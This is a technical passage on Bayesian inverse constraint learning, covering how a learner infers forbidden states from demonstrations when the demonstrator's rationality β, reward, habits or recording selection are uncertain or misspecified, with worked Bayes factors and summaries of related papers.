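If all twenty trips go through x, the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, so no finite value fits best. The trips still rule out low values, because a demonstrator with β = 0.1 would produce this record only about once in 160 million attempts. Calibration can give a good lower limit on β even without a useful upper limit. The lower limit matters more when a ban on x is suspected, because at low β five detours would be unsurprising even without one.

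Scobee and Sastry recorded people crossing an empty floor and learned a reward from the recordings. The recordings served to calibrate β, because the scale of the learned reward includes β.

Calibration can fail if the constraint already applied when the recordings were made. Suppose the learner fits β to the five trips through y, assuming that everything is open. It gets β = 0.27, and at that value the factor for a ban on x is only 26. The detours lower the estimate of β, and a lower β makes detours more likely even without a ban, so they become weaker evidence for one.

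A β calibrated on one task may also not carry over to the next. People can be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another, so *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality level. After the robot asks a person to pay attention to certain features, it interprets the next demonstrations with a high rationality level for those features and a low one for the rest. Similarly, a β measured when someone was in a hurry could be too high for the same person on a stroll.

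**Inferring β together with the constraints.** The learner can instead treat β as another unknown, give it a prior, and average it out:

P(C | D) ∝ P(C) Σ P(D | C, β) P(β)

The sum runs over the possible values of β. Suppose these are 0.1 and 5, with equal prior weight. For five trips through y, the likelihoods are:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing off limits | 0.0054 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0027 |
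| x off limits | 0.063 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Dividing the averages gives a Bayes factor of about 198 for the ban on x. The learner should average the likelihoods before dividing, because averaging the two Bayes factors, 11.7 and 7 × 10¹⁰, would give nearly 4 × 10¹⁰ and overstate the evidence for a ban. That average is huge only because the trips are so unlikely when β = 5 and nothing is off limits. A learner that is unsure of β can also explain the trips without a ban, by supposing that β is 0.1.

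With bans on z also included, the probability that x is banned is 0.95 and the probability that β is 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The factor for x still depends on the prior on β. It falls to 32 if β = 0.1 has a prior weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and rises to about 1,700 if β = 5 has that weight.

When β is uncertain, the factor for x depends on which permitted routes the demonstrator takes. If one of the five trips goes through z instead of y, the factor drops from 198 to 11.7. A demonstrator with β = 5 who couldn't use x would choose z over y only about three times in ten million, so after a trip through z, β is almost certainly 0.1.

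Averaging over β mostly fixes the original false alarm. Of the five-trip sets in which an unconstrained demonstrator with β = 0.1 happens to avoid x, 92% include both y and z. In those cases, the averaging learner gives x a 0.56 probability of being off limits, which is too high but far from certain. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the learner has to calculate trajectory probabilities for every combination of constraint set and β.

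### Telling noise from a ban

A low β or a constraint can explain why a demonstrator gave up reward that seemed to be available. A single detour can't show whether a constraint blocked the better route or the demonstrator chose imprecisely.

Repetition in one place favours a ban. Five trips through y are 4.5 times as probable under β = 5 as under β = 0.1, after averaging over the possible bans in each case, because an imprecise demonstrator would probably have varied the route. (This relies on reading the noise as error. A stable dislike of x would look just as consistent as a ban.)

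When detours are scattered over many places, noise explains them better than constraints do. Suppose the demonstrator makes one trip in each of ten buildings, each with its own x, y and z and the same three rewards, and takes the second-best route every time. A precise demonstrator would do this only if x were off limits in nearly every building, which is very improbable when each cell has a prior probability of 0.1 of being off limits. A low β explains all ten detours. The trips favour β = 0.1 over β = 5 by about 440,000 to 1, and the posterior probability that x is off limits in any one building is only 0.16.

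The learner can also estimate β from choices that have nothing to do with x. Suppose the demonstrator chooses ten times between two paths that are known to be open, and always takes the one that is better by one unit. These choices are nearly 600 times as likely under β = 5 as under β = 0.1. They might come from elsewhere in the same recording, in which case the learner needs no extra data to calibrate β.

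Finally, the learner or an experimenter can increase the reward for the route through x. With 20 more units of reward, even an unconstrained demonstrator with β = 0.1 will use that route on 82% of trips. Five more trips that avoid x would then give a factor of about 6,000 in favour of a ban, so the conclusion no longer depends on assuming a high β.

If the learner can ask for demonstrations, it can look for situations like these. Brown, Cui and Niekum's method samples rewards from the posterior and calculates, for each state, how much the robot's current plan could lose under each sample. The robot then asks for help in the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest. In one grid world, asking about random states took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Their method learned rewards and kept the rationality coefficient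 fixed, but a learner could apply the same idea to constraints by sampling constraint sets and values of β, then asking about states where the samples differ on what is safe.

### Experiments with the wrong β

The measurements in this area come from reward learning, because Scobee and Sastry, and later McPherson and colleagues, ran their grid tests of constraint inference with demonstrators that matched the learner's model.

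*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study. Simulated demonstrators crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the learner inferred the reward for each of four colours. It considered 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled to the same overall size. This makes the test more relevant to constraint inference than most reward learning, because the learner couldn't compensate for an error in β by rescaling the reward.

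Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that assumed β = 1, one that knew the true β, and one that estimated it. To estimate β, they gave the demonstrator four known rewards and collected five demonstrations for each. The mean error in β was about 0.05. Each learner then saw five demonstrations of an unknown reward. The researchers measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent loses by following the inferred reward.

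When the true β was well below 1, the learner that estimated β had about the same regret as the learner given the true value, while the learner that fixed β at 1 had much higher regret. When the true β was above 1, all three had similar regret. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it if no accurate estimate is available.

They support this advice with some theory. If the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that assumes too high a β can rule out the true reward because of one mistake. The same argument applies to constraints. In the false-alarm example, the true hypothesis was that nothing is off limits, and a learner could rule it out in the same way.

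They also argue that underestimating β is safe with an optimal demonstrator, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax. With the denominator included, a false reward that favours the demonstrator's choice by a wider margin can fit better than the true one. For constraints, all the evidence for a ban comes from the denominator, and the learner that watched twenty optimal trips through x became nearly certain of two bans that didn't exist. Regret on the original task wouldn't reveal this error. Erring on the low side is therefore a reasonable way to avoid false bans on tempting states, but it doesn't prevent errors in the rest of the posterior.

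Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations for each of five rewards using deliberately slippery controls. For each person and reward, the researchers estimated β from the person's demonstrations for the other four rewards. The learner did better with this estimate than with β = 1. The estimate made little difference when people compared two trajectories, which they found easy. Calibration worked because the researchers could tell people which reward to pursue, which they acknowledge may be difficult elsewhere. In simulations, estimating β helped with some systematic biases but not others.

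Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with the Boltzmann action likelihood. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and tried every pairing of a demonstrator's value with a learner's. They ran each pairing over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, then compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly optimal action.

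With little data, the learner did best when it was set to assume a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality, β, was better than overestimating it. This is plausibly because a low β makes the learner rely more on its prior, which is useful when there is only one demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring β alongside the reward to future work.

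The size of the error in β matters as well as its direction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows mathematically that the expert's suboptimality under the learner's assumptions grows with the square of the mismatch in β. A small error should therefore have little effect on a reward learner. It can still matter in constraint inference, because its effect on the Bayes factor compounds with each further demonstration.

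In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate a separate β for each demonstrator along with their shared reward. Their method, IRLEED, also lets each demonstrator's reward deviate from the shared one, so a demonstrator can be precise but pursue a slightly wrong reward. It raises a demonstrator's β when they earn more than the model predicts and lowers it when they earn less. Demonstrators with a higher β have more influence on the estimate of the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that standard maximum-entropy learning, which treats all demonstrators as one expert, can do no better than the average demonstrator.

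IRLEED was tested in a grid world on 121 combinations of precision and reward error, with five demonstrators, 40 trajectories from each, and 100 random seeds per combination. On average, its policies did 30.3% better than those from the standard method. Much of this improvement came from modelling the reward errors, since the gain was greatest when demonstrators were precise but wrong about the reward.

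In one setting of the simulated control tasks, demonstrators were noisy but had no reward error, which makes it closer to a pure test of β. In a pole-balancing task, IRLEED matched the best demonstrator, while the same algorithm without the individual estimates reached 92% of that level. In a spacecraft-landing task that used only recorded data, IRLEED reached 118% and the version without individual estimates reached 105%. These gains are smaller than when the demonstrators also had reward errors. IRLEED still estimated each demonstrator's reward error in this setting, so we can't credit the whole gain to β.

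Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. It could fit the data with no shared reward and a different personal reward for each demonstrator, so they penalise large personal terms. A constraint learner with a fixed nominal reward could use the individual values of β more simply. At β = 5, one trip through y multiplies the odds of a ban on x by 149, while at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by only 1.6. One detour by a precise demonstrator is therefore about as much evidence as ten by an erratic one, provided the learner can tell which demonstrator is which.

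## What the likelihood says about each unvisited state

A planner often needs to know whether one particular state is safe to enter, but the posterior gives probabilities for whole constraint sets. To get the probability for a single state s, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the constraint sets that contain it:

P(s is forbidden | D) = Σ P(C | D), summed over every C that contains s

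The examples below use the trajectory-level likelihood with absolute bans, β = 1, and the same independent prior of 0.1 for every cell.

### Visited, attractive and unattractive states

After five trips through y, the three cells of the original example have very different probabilities:

| Cell | Share of trips through it with no constraint | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| y (visited) | 27% | 0.10 | 0 |
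| x (attractive but avoided) | 72% | 0.10 | 0.985 |
| z (unattractive) | 1.3% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The visits to y rule out every constraint set that contains y. The detours are much more probable under the sets that contain x than under those that don't. State z is unattractive to the demonstrator, so the observed behaviour is almost equally probable whether or not a set contains z, and the probability that z is constrained stays close to its prior. The diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's program missed was unattractive in the same way.

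Under these assumptions, the probability that an unvisited state is banned can't fall below its prior, because banning the state never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. Only a visit can show that a state is allowed. A low probability on a map may therefore mean that the demonstrator visited that state, or that the learner started with a low prior and learned nothing about it.

Whether a state is attractive depends on the task, on β, on which other states are open, and on the learner's model of what the demonstrator could physically do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rely on a learned model of the system's motion. If that model wrongly allows a car to take a bend at high speed, the learner may infer a constraint to explain why no demonstrator did. Zhang and colleagues analyse this sensitivity for constraints with a known mathematical form.

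### Two cells that share the blame

Suppose the route through x has two cells, x1 followed by x2, with no way out between them. Each cell has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden. The route is blocked if either cell is forbidden, which has a prior probability of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

After five trips through y, the Bayes factor in favour of a blocked route is about 608, averaging over whether z is open. The odds of a blocked route are therefore 0.19/0.81 × 608, or about 143 to 1, which is a probability of 0.993. The posterior for the two cells is:

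| Forbidden cells on the route | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.007 |
| x1 only | 0.470 |
| x2 only | 0.470 |
| both | 0.052 |

Adding the rows that contain x1 gives a probability of 0.52 that x1 is banned, and the probability for x2 is the same. The learner assigns a probability close to 1 to the route being blocked, but the demonstrations can't show which cell blocks it. Banning either cell removes exactly the same trajectory, so both bans have the same likelihood.

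More trips through y push the probability that the route is blocked towards 1, but the probability that any given cell is forbidden only approaches 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. On a longer route, each cell's probability is lower. With ten cells in a row, each with a prior of 0.1, the same five trips raise the probability of a blocked route above 0.999, but the probability that any given cell is forbidden is only 0.15.

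### What a map of probabilities hides

A map that shows 0.52 for both x1 and x2 leaves out how the two bans are related. The route would be blocked with probability 0.52 if the cells were always forbidden together, and 0.77 if they were independent. Here the probability is 0.993, because the detours make it very unlikely that both cells are open.

Suppose a planner treats a cell as closed only if its probability of being forbidden is above 0.9. Both cells fall below this threshold, so the planner takes the best route and almost certainly breaks a constraint. A threshold of 0.5 would close both cells, but it would fail on the ten-cell route, where each cell has a 0.15 probability of being forbidden. Multiplying the cells' probabilities of being open also fails, because it gives the two-cell route a 23% chance of being open, more than thirty times the correct value.

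A planner that has only the map can calculate that the probability of a violation anywhere on a route is at most the sum of the probabilities for its cells. For x1 and x2 the sum is above 1, so the planner can't rule out that the route is certain to be blocked. This bound holds however the bans are related, but a planner that relies on it can reject safe routes, especially long ones, because the probabilities for ten cells still at their prior of 0.1 already add up to 1.

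Some learning methods keep only this kind of map. Liu and colleagues describe one that gives each state-action pair its own Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Separate distributions can represent doubt about x1 and about x2, but not the near certainty that at least one is forbidden. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Bayesian methods of this type approximate the posterior with a simpler family of distributions and return its mean as a single estimate. In the two-cell example, the mean would give each cell a 48% probability of being allowed.

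The alternative is to plan with whole constraint sets. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, find all the constraints under which the demonstrations are locally optimal. Their likelihood is the same for each of these constraints and zero for the rest, so the posterior is the prior restricted to these constraints. They then look for a trajectory whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the accepted risk. This probability is the total posterior probability of the constraints that the whole trajectory satisfies.

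A state is guaranteed safe if it is safe under every remaining constraint, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every one. In the two-cell example, neither x1 nor x2 would be guaranteed unsafe, even if the demonstrator were a perfect optimiser. Staying within the guaranteed-safe states isn't always practical, because they can form a tiny or disconnected region.

When the exact calculation is too hard, approximate planners use constraints sampled from the posterior. One planner looks for a route that violates as few of the samples as possible. This preserves the relation between x1 and x2, because about 99 of every 100 samples block the route. Another uses the samples to estimate a separate probability of safety for each step, which can lose that relation.

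### States with no way back

If the agent in the two-cell example can't stop or turn round, entering x1 leads to a violation whenever x1 or x2 is forbidden. The probability that x1 is forbidden is 0.52, but the probability that entering it leads to a violation is 0.993. A planner that thresholds the second probability would avoid the route.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri and colleagues, generalises this point. It distinguishes the failure set, the states where something has already gone wrong, from its backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set and every state from which the agent can't guarantee avoiding it under the worst possible disturbance.

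Qadri and colleagues first prove that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube is enough to avoid failure. In the other direction, an expert who entered the tube would end up in the failure set, so an expert who never fails must also stay out of the tube. (This treats the disturbance as an opponent. If the wind isn't actually trying to cause a crash, a driver could cross part of the tube and survive.)

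They then prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' algorithm recovers the tube. It starts with a learner that knows of no constraint and behaves randomly enough to visit every state. It then scores each state by

log(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it)

The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert also behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube, so the score is finite everywhere else. The tube is therefore exactly the set of states with an infinite score.

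The proof depends on knowing the expert's visit rates exactly. With only a few recordings, a permitted but unattractive state such as z would also have an infinite score, because the expert had not visited it in any of them.

A Bayesian learner would conclude only that a smaller set is more probable than the full tube. The failure set, the tube and any set in between rule out the same trajectories, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1 and their relative probability depends only on the prior. Each extra ban divides the prior probability by nine. If x2 is the true failure, a ban on x2 alone is therefore nine times as probable as a ban on both x1 and x2, but just as probable as a mistaken ban on x1 alone.

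Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the less agile car by up to 0.7. For each car, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They calculated the true tube numerically on a grid of 8 million combinations of position and heading.

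The learned constraints looked similar to the true tubes, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers suggest that constraint learning seemed to recover the failure set itself because so many earlier experiments used agile systems.

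For some purposes, the tube is more useful than the failure set. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a learned constraint to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions as little as possible to keep the system safe. The filter has to act while failure is still avoidable, so it must be trained on the boundary of the tube. In four simulated systems, their filters performed about as well as filters trained with the correct safety labels. They warn that the learned set will be too large if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, because the learner will label states unsafe when the controller would have used them and the expert did not.

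### When the dynamics change

A constraint learned from a less agile car is too strict for a more agile one, as in the earlier example of the car with better brakes. It may even leave the more agile car with no permitted route.

Moving from a very agile car to a less agile one causes no such loss. The first car's tube is almost the same as the obstacle, and a planner that knows the second car's dynamics can work out when to start braking. But a controller that only checks whether the next state is forbidden would brake too late.

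Qadri and colleagues claim that the constraint inferred from a moderately agile car is again too strict for a less agile one, but this seems to be a mistake. By their own account, the moderately agile car's tube contains the obstacle and lies inside the less agile car's tube. Any policy that keeps the less agile car safe stays out of the larger tube and therefore out of the smaller one, so the inherited constraint rules out nothing that car could safely do.

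They suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. In the two-cell example, a more agile demonstrator might enter x1 and turn off before x2. This would show that x1 is allowed and raise the probability that x2 is forbidden from 0.52 to 0.985. They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the vehicle, such as whether it has hit something.

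Learned rewards can have similar problems. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, without restrictions on the form of the reward, a learned reward need not carry over to new constraints and even slightly different transition probabilities. It also shows that suitable restrictions can fix this.

### What varied tasks add

Changing the start, the goal or the reward affects which states are attractive. Suppose the goal moves so that the route through z is worth −4 and the route through x is worth −8. One trip through z would show that it is allowed. Five trips through y would raise the probability that z is forbidden from 0.12 to 0.99. The learner would find out much more about z from either result than from five more trips to the old goal.

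A new task can also separate x1 from x2. Suppose the best route in this task is worth −4 and passes through x1 but not x2, while a route known to be open is worth −5. The demonstrator takes the open route five times. The learner now has a second reason to suspect x1, and a ban on x1 also explains the detours in the first task, so x2 is no longer under suspicion:

| Evidence | Probability that x1 is forbidden | Probability that x2 is forbidden |
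|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Second task only | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Higher value from the two maps | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both tasks in one likelihood | 0.999 | 0.10 |

The learner has to combine the tasks before it reduces the posterior to a map. Averaging the two maps or taking the higher value still marks x2 as possibly banned, because neither map shows that a ban on x1 alone would explain the first task.

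In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint shared by several tasks, and Kim and colleagues later tested it in a maze. A simulated four-legged robot had ten tasks, with different starts on the left and goals on the right. It could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A constraint learned from a single task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. Their method isn't Bayesian, but we would expect the separately learned constraints to fail based on the table.

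Recovering a constraint everywhere takes much more variety. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with the constraint limiting the reward in every one. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves would need 648 policies. They consider this too ambitious and aim instead for a constraint that works well on average for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks their guarantee requires grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of task that makes previously unattractive states attractive.

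Varied tasks can help even when the rewards are unknown. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider limits on average costs. If two policies each stay within such a limit, any mixture of them does too, so the method allows all mixtures of the demonstrated policies and nothing else. Because it has no access to the rewards, it can't distinguish an attractive state that demonstrators avoided from one that none of them wanted to visit.

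The allowed set grows only as demonstrators with different aims reveal more safe behaviour. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward from this caution eventually disappears if the demonstrators' aims have the same distribution as the new tasks. The proof covers perfect optimisers and demonstrators who choose whole policies by a softmax rule. For softmax demonstrators with β = 1, two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe set with four corners, their formula requires about 2 billion demonstrated policies to bring the probability of any loss below 5%. This is a worst-case bound, and in their driving simulation the method learned safe behaviour that carried over to new tasks.

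## Demonstrators who do not fit the model

No value of β makes a route with lower nominal reward more probable than one with higher nominal reward, so changing β can't correct the likelihood if the demonstrator ranks the routes differently. It also can't correct for trips that depend on one another or for recordings the learner never received.

### A wrong nominal reward

In the three-route example, suppose that the road through x is noisy but nothing is off limits. The learner assigns that route a reward of −4, while the demonstrator's reward for it is −6. At β = 1, this demonstrator takes y on 71% of trips and x on 26%, and avoids x five times in a row with probability 0.22. From five such trips, the learner computes a factor of 596 in favour of a ban on x. With the correct reward, the factor would be 4.5.

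If all five trips go through y, the learner's probability that x is off limits is 0.985 instead of 0.33. Setting β to 0 reduces the factor only to 7.6, because even then the learner expects trips through x as often as trips through y.

A learner that uses finite penalties makes a milder mistake. Given enough trips, its penalty for x converges to 2, which is how much the demonstrator dislikes the noise. It then predicts the demonstrator's behaviour correctly but mistakes this dislike for a constraint.

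A reward learned from baseline recordings of the same people, like the one Scobee and Sastry learned on the empty floor, would include the effect of noise if the road was already noisy. It would also include the effect of any ban already in force. A dislike that develops later would still look like a new ban.

### Habit and ignorance

Habit makes repeated trips count as one observation, as a stable preference does. Someone who walks to work through y every day may have chosen that route only once. If so, five walks contribute a factor of 3.59 rather than 596.

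The learner usually doesn't know whether the trips are habit or fresh choices, but it can allow for both. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to the demonstrator having chosen once and repeated that choice, and 0.9 to five separate choices, the factor for a ban on x is 29. Even a small chance of habit removes most of the evidence because, without a ban, a demonstrator repeating one choice would pick y on all five trips in about one set of trips in four, compared with about one in 760 for a demonstrator choosing separately each time.

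Further identical trips don't help. After twenty trips through y, the factor falls to 16, because a demonstrator who made a fresh choice each trip would probably have tried z by then, even if they couldn't use x. Habit is now the more likely explanation for the record whether or not x is off limits.

Ignorance is harder to detect. A demonstrator who has never heard of the route through x chooses between y and z, exactly like one who must not use x. Every possible recording has the same probability under both explanations, so the learner can't tell them apart from any number of trips. It has to rely on its prior, ask the demonstrator, or record people who know the area.

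### Selected recordings

People often keep only the runs that went well. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry work out what this does in a random environment, where an agent can slip into a state with no permitted actions. They assume that nobody would offer such a run as a demonstration. If action a leads to such a state with probability p(a), a share p(a) of its uses is missing from the data, and the learner should expect to see a with probability

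P(a | s, kept) = P(a | s)(1 − p(a)) / Σ_b P(b | s)(1 − p(b))

Suppose a driver chooses equally often between an icy road and a dry one, and 80% of the trips on ice end in a ditch. Someone deletes the recordings of those trips. The icy road then accounts for half of the driver's trips but only a sixth of the remaining recordings. If ten recordings all show the dry road, a learner that ignores the deletions computes a Bayes factor of 1,024 in favour of a ban on the icy road, while one that corrects for them computes 6.2.

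The correction requires knowing how often each action fails and which runs were deleted. Scobee and Sastry also adjust the transition probabilities, because the ice never leads to the ditch in the surviving recordings. They stress that the adjusted probabilities describe the recordings, not the real system. A planner that used them to choose a road would treat the ice as safe.

Filtering demonstrations does less harm when the filter is based on the constraint. The absence of trips through x is still evidence of a ban if someone deleted them because x is off limits, but not if they deleted them because the GPS signal fails there.

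### Risk and short sight

Suppose one route is worth −5 for certain and another yields 0 or −8 with equal probability. The risky route averages −4, so a learner that compares averages assigns a probability of only 27% to the demonstrator declining it at β = 1. Five refusals then favour a ban on the risky route by a factor of 711. But a cautious demonstrator might treat the gamble as if it were worth −6, and would then decline it five times in a row with probability 0.21 even if neither route were banned. A baseline recorded on roads without risk wouldn't reveal this caution.

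*Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022) leaves such attitudes to future work, including those described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses against gains. McPherson argues that people reason badly about odds when asked, but that an expert's practised intuition accounts for them well, so demonstrations may be a better source of information than questions. This is plausible for risks that an expert meets every day, but less so for rare accidents, of which the expert has little experience. McPherson's own test of constraint inference used simulated demonstrators rather than human experts.

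Short-sighted demonstrators can cause the same error even when the routes carry no risk. If each route is split into two legs, worth −3 and −1 for x, −1 and −4 for y, and −4 and −4 for z, the totals stay the same, so the learner still computes 596 after five trips without x. But a demonstrator who considers only the first leg prefers y, and avoids x on all five trips with probability 0.55.

A demonstrator may also look ahead but predict badly. McPherson studied this in people who supervise robots and intervene when they expect a collision. In his model, each supervisor has their own idea of how sharply the robot can turn, and intervenes when the robot seems about to lose its last chance to avoid an obstacle. To fit the model, his program imagines a range of cars, from agile to sluggish, and calculates a safety margin for each car at every position. It then picks the car for which the supervisor's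 interventions occur at the most consistent margin.

Three people's learned safe sets resembled the one calculated from the robot's true motion, three resembled a more conservative one, and five reflected a preference for gradual, early turns. When robots stayed within the learned safe sets, supervisors made significantly fewer unnecessary interventions than with a standard safety controller. There was no significant difference between the learned sets and a simpler controller that treated every obstacle as larger than it was.

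These people were supervising rather than demonstrating, but the same error could affect constraint inference. A driver who underestimates the car's agility will keep well clear of an obstacle. A learner that assumes the driver knows the car's true agility may infer from the wide gap that the obstacle is larger than it is.

### Deliberate trade-offs

People also break rules on purpose. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. Unlike accidental violations, deliberate ones depend on what the demonstrator stands to gain.

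In the earlier example with a penalty of 10 on x, one trip through x divided the odds of the penalty by about 6,100. Suppose that trip was an emergency in which x was better than y by 15 units instead of 1. Even with the penalty, the demonstrator would then take x with probability 0.993, so the trip is almost no evidence against the penalty. A learner that applies the everyday reward to every trip will wrongly conclude that x is probably open. If the learner models the constraint as an absolute ban, knowing about the emergency doesn't help, because a ban gives the trip probability zero whatever the reward.

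Glazier and colleagues learn a penalty for each feature of a step, using maximum causal entropy. In their grid, the features are 81 positions, eight directions of movement and three colours. To judge whether a penalty r amounts to a constraint, they convert it to a number between 0 and 1:

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − σ)/σ))

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the constraints. ζ is described as the probability that a step is forbidden, but it isn't a posterior probability. A penalty of zero gives ζ = 0.27 regardless of how much data supports that penalty, and a large penalty gives a high ζ even if the learner estimated the penalty from two recordings.

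With a threshold of 0.6 on ζ, their program produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more. It also recovered penalties on random grids where actions sometimes failed. But the penalties in these tests were all 50, compared with 4 for a straight step. A simulated demonstrator would therefore take a detour of a dozen steps rather than violate a constraint, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method handles the trade-offs that motivated it.

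### Several aims in one data set

When recordings come from several people, no single nominal reward may fit them all. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that there are K types of demonstrator, each with its own reward R_k, and that all of them obey the same constraints. The probability of a trajectory is an average over the types:

P(ξ | C) = Σ_k π_k exp(R_k(ξ)) · 1[ξ is feasible under C] / Z_k(C)

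where π_k is the share of trajectories that come from type k. Their program alternates between estimating which type produced each trajectory and updating the rewards, the shares and the constraints.

Suppose half of all drivers value the three routes as the learner does, while the other half dislike the road through x and value that route at −9. If five different drivers all take y, the factor for a ban on x is 10. If one driver of unknown type takes y five times, the factor is only 2.2, because all five trips may reflect the same dislike. Shah and colleagues draw a type separately for each trajectory, which fits the case of five drivers. A learner with several recordings per person should draw one type for each person, which requires knowing who made each recording.

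In their own test, allowing for two types made little difference. They compared K = 2 with K = 1 over the 50 data sets of the grass-and-rocks test:

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Inferred bans that were correct | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Mean squared error of the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |

The improvement in likelihood was statistically significant, but the differences in the table are small compared with the variation between data sets. In a separate comparison on a 5-by-5 grid, two earlier methods that take the reward as given had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. If the tests are comparable, most of the advantage over those methods comes from learning the reward rather than from separating the types.

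Learning the reward can also introduce redundancy. The program both gave water a negative reward and banned it, although either would explain why nobody entered it. The user must also choose K, the number of types, in advance. With too few types, the program merges different aims into one distorted reward, and with too many, it splits one aim into duplicates. Shah and colleagues suggest inferring K from the data.

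### What the theory of reward learning shows

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with the wrong model of behaviour will still infer a usable reward. They assume unlimited data and count a learned reward as usable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

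| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann action | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong β |
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |

None of these models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities.

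Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the learned reward with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rewards are opposites. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the learned and true rewards can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 or exceed it. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards at a distance close to 1. For instance, two demonstrators with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random.

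Not all of these results carry over to constraint inference with a known reward. The tolerance of a wrong β disappears, because it depends on the learner being free to rescale the reward. The negative results may not apply either, because they rely on pairs of very different rewards that produce the same or nearly the same behaviour, and fixing the reward may remove those pairs. Skalse and Abate note in both papers that restricting the possible rewards can have this effect, but the restricted set must contain the true reward, and in the noisy road case it doesn't.

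Suppose bans are absolute, the learner uses the trajectory-level likelihood, and the demonstrator never breaks a ban and takes every permitted trajectory with at least some fixed positive probability. The demonstrator will eventually visit every permitted state, which rules out any ban on it. Each demonstration also adds support for every true ban that removes a feasible trajectory. The posterior therefore settles on constraint sets that rule out exactly the right trajectories, provided the prior allows them, even if the learner has the wrong β, reward or discount factor.

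This can take a long time. A driver who values x at −9 uses it about once in 58 trips, and has an even chance of not using it in 40 trips. After 40 trips without x, the learner's factor for a false ban is about 10²². The result also fails if habit or ignorance keeps the demonstrator from ever using x. It doesn't extend to the Boltzmann action likelihood, under which a true ban can lose support even if no one violates it.

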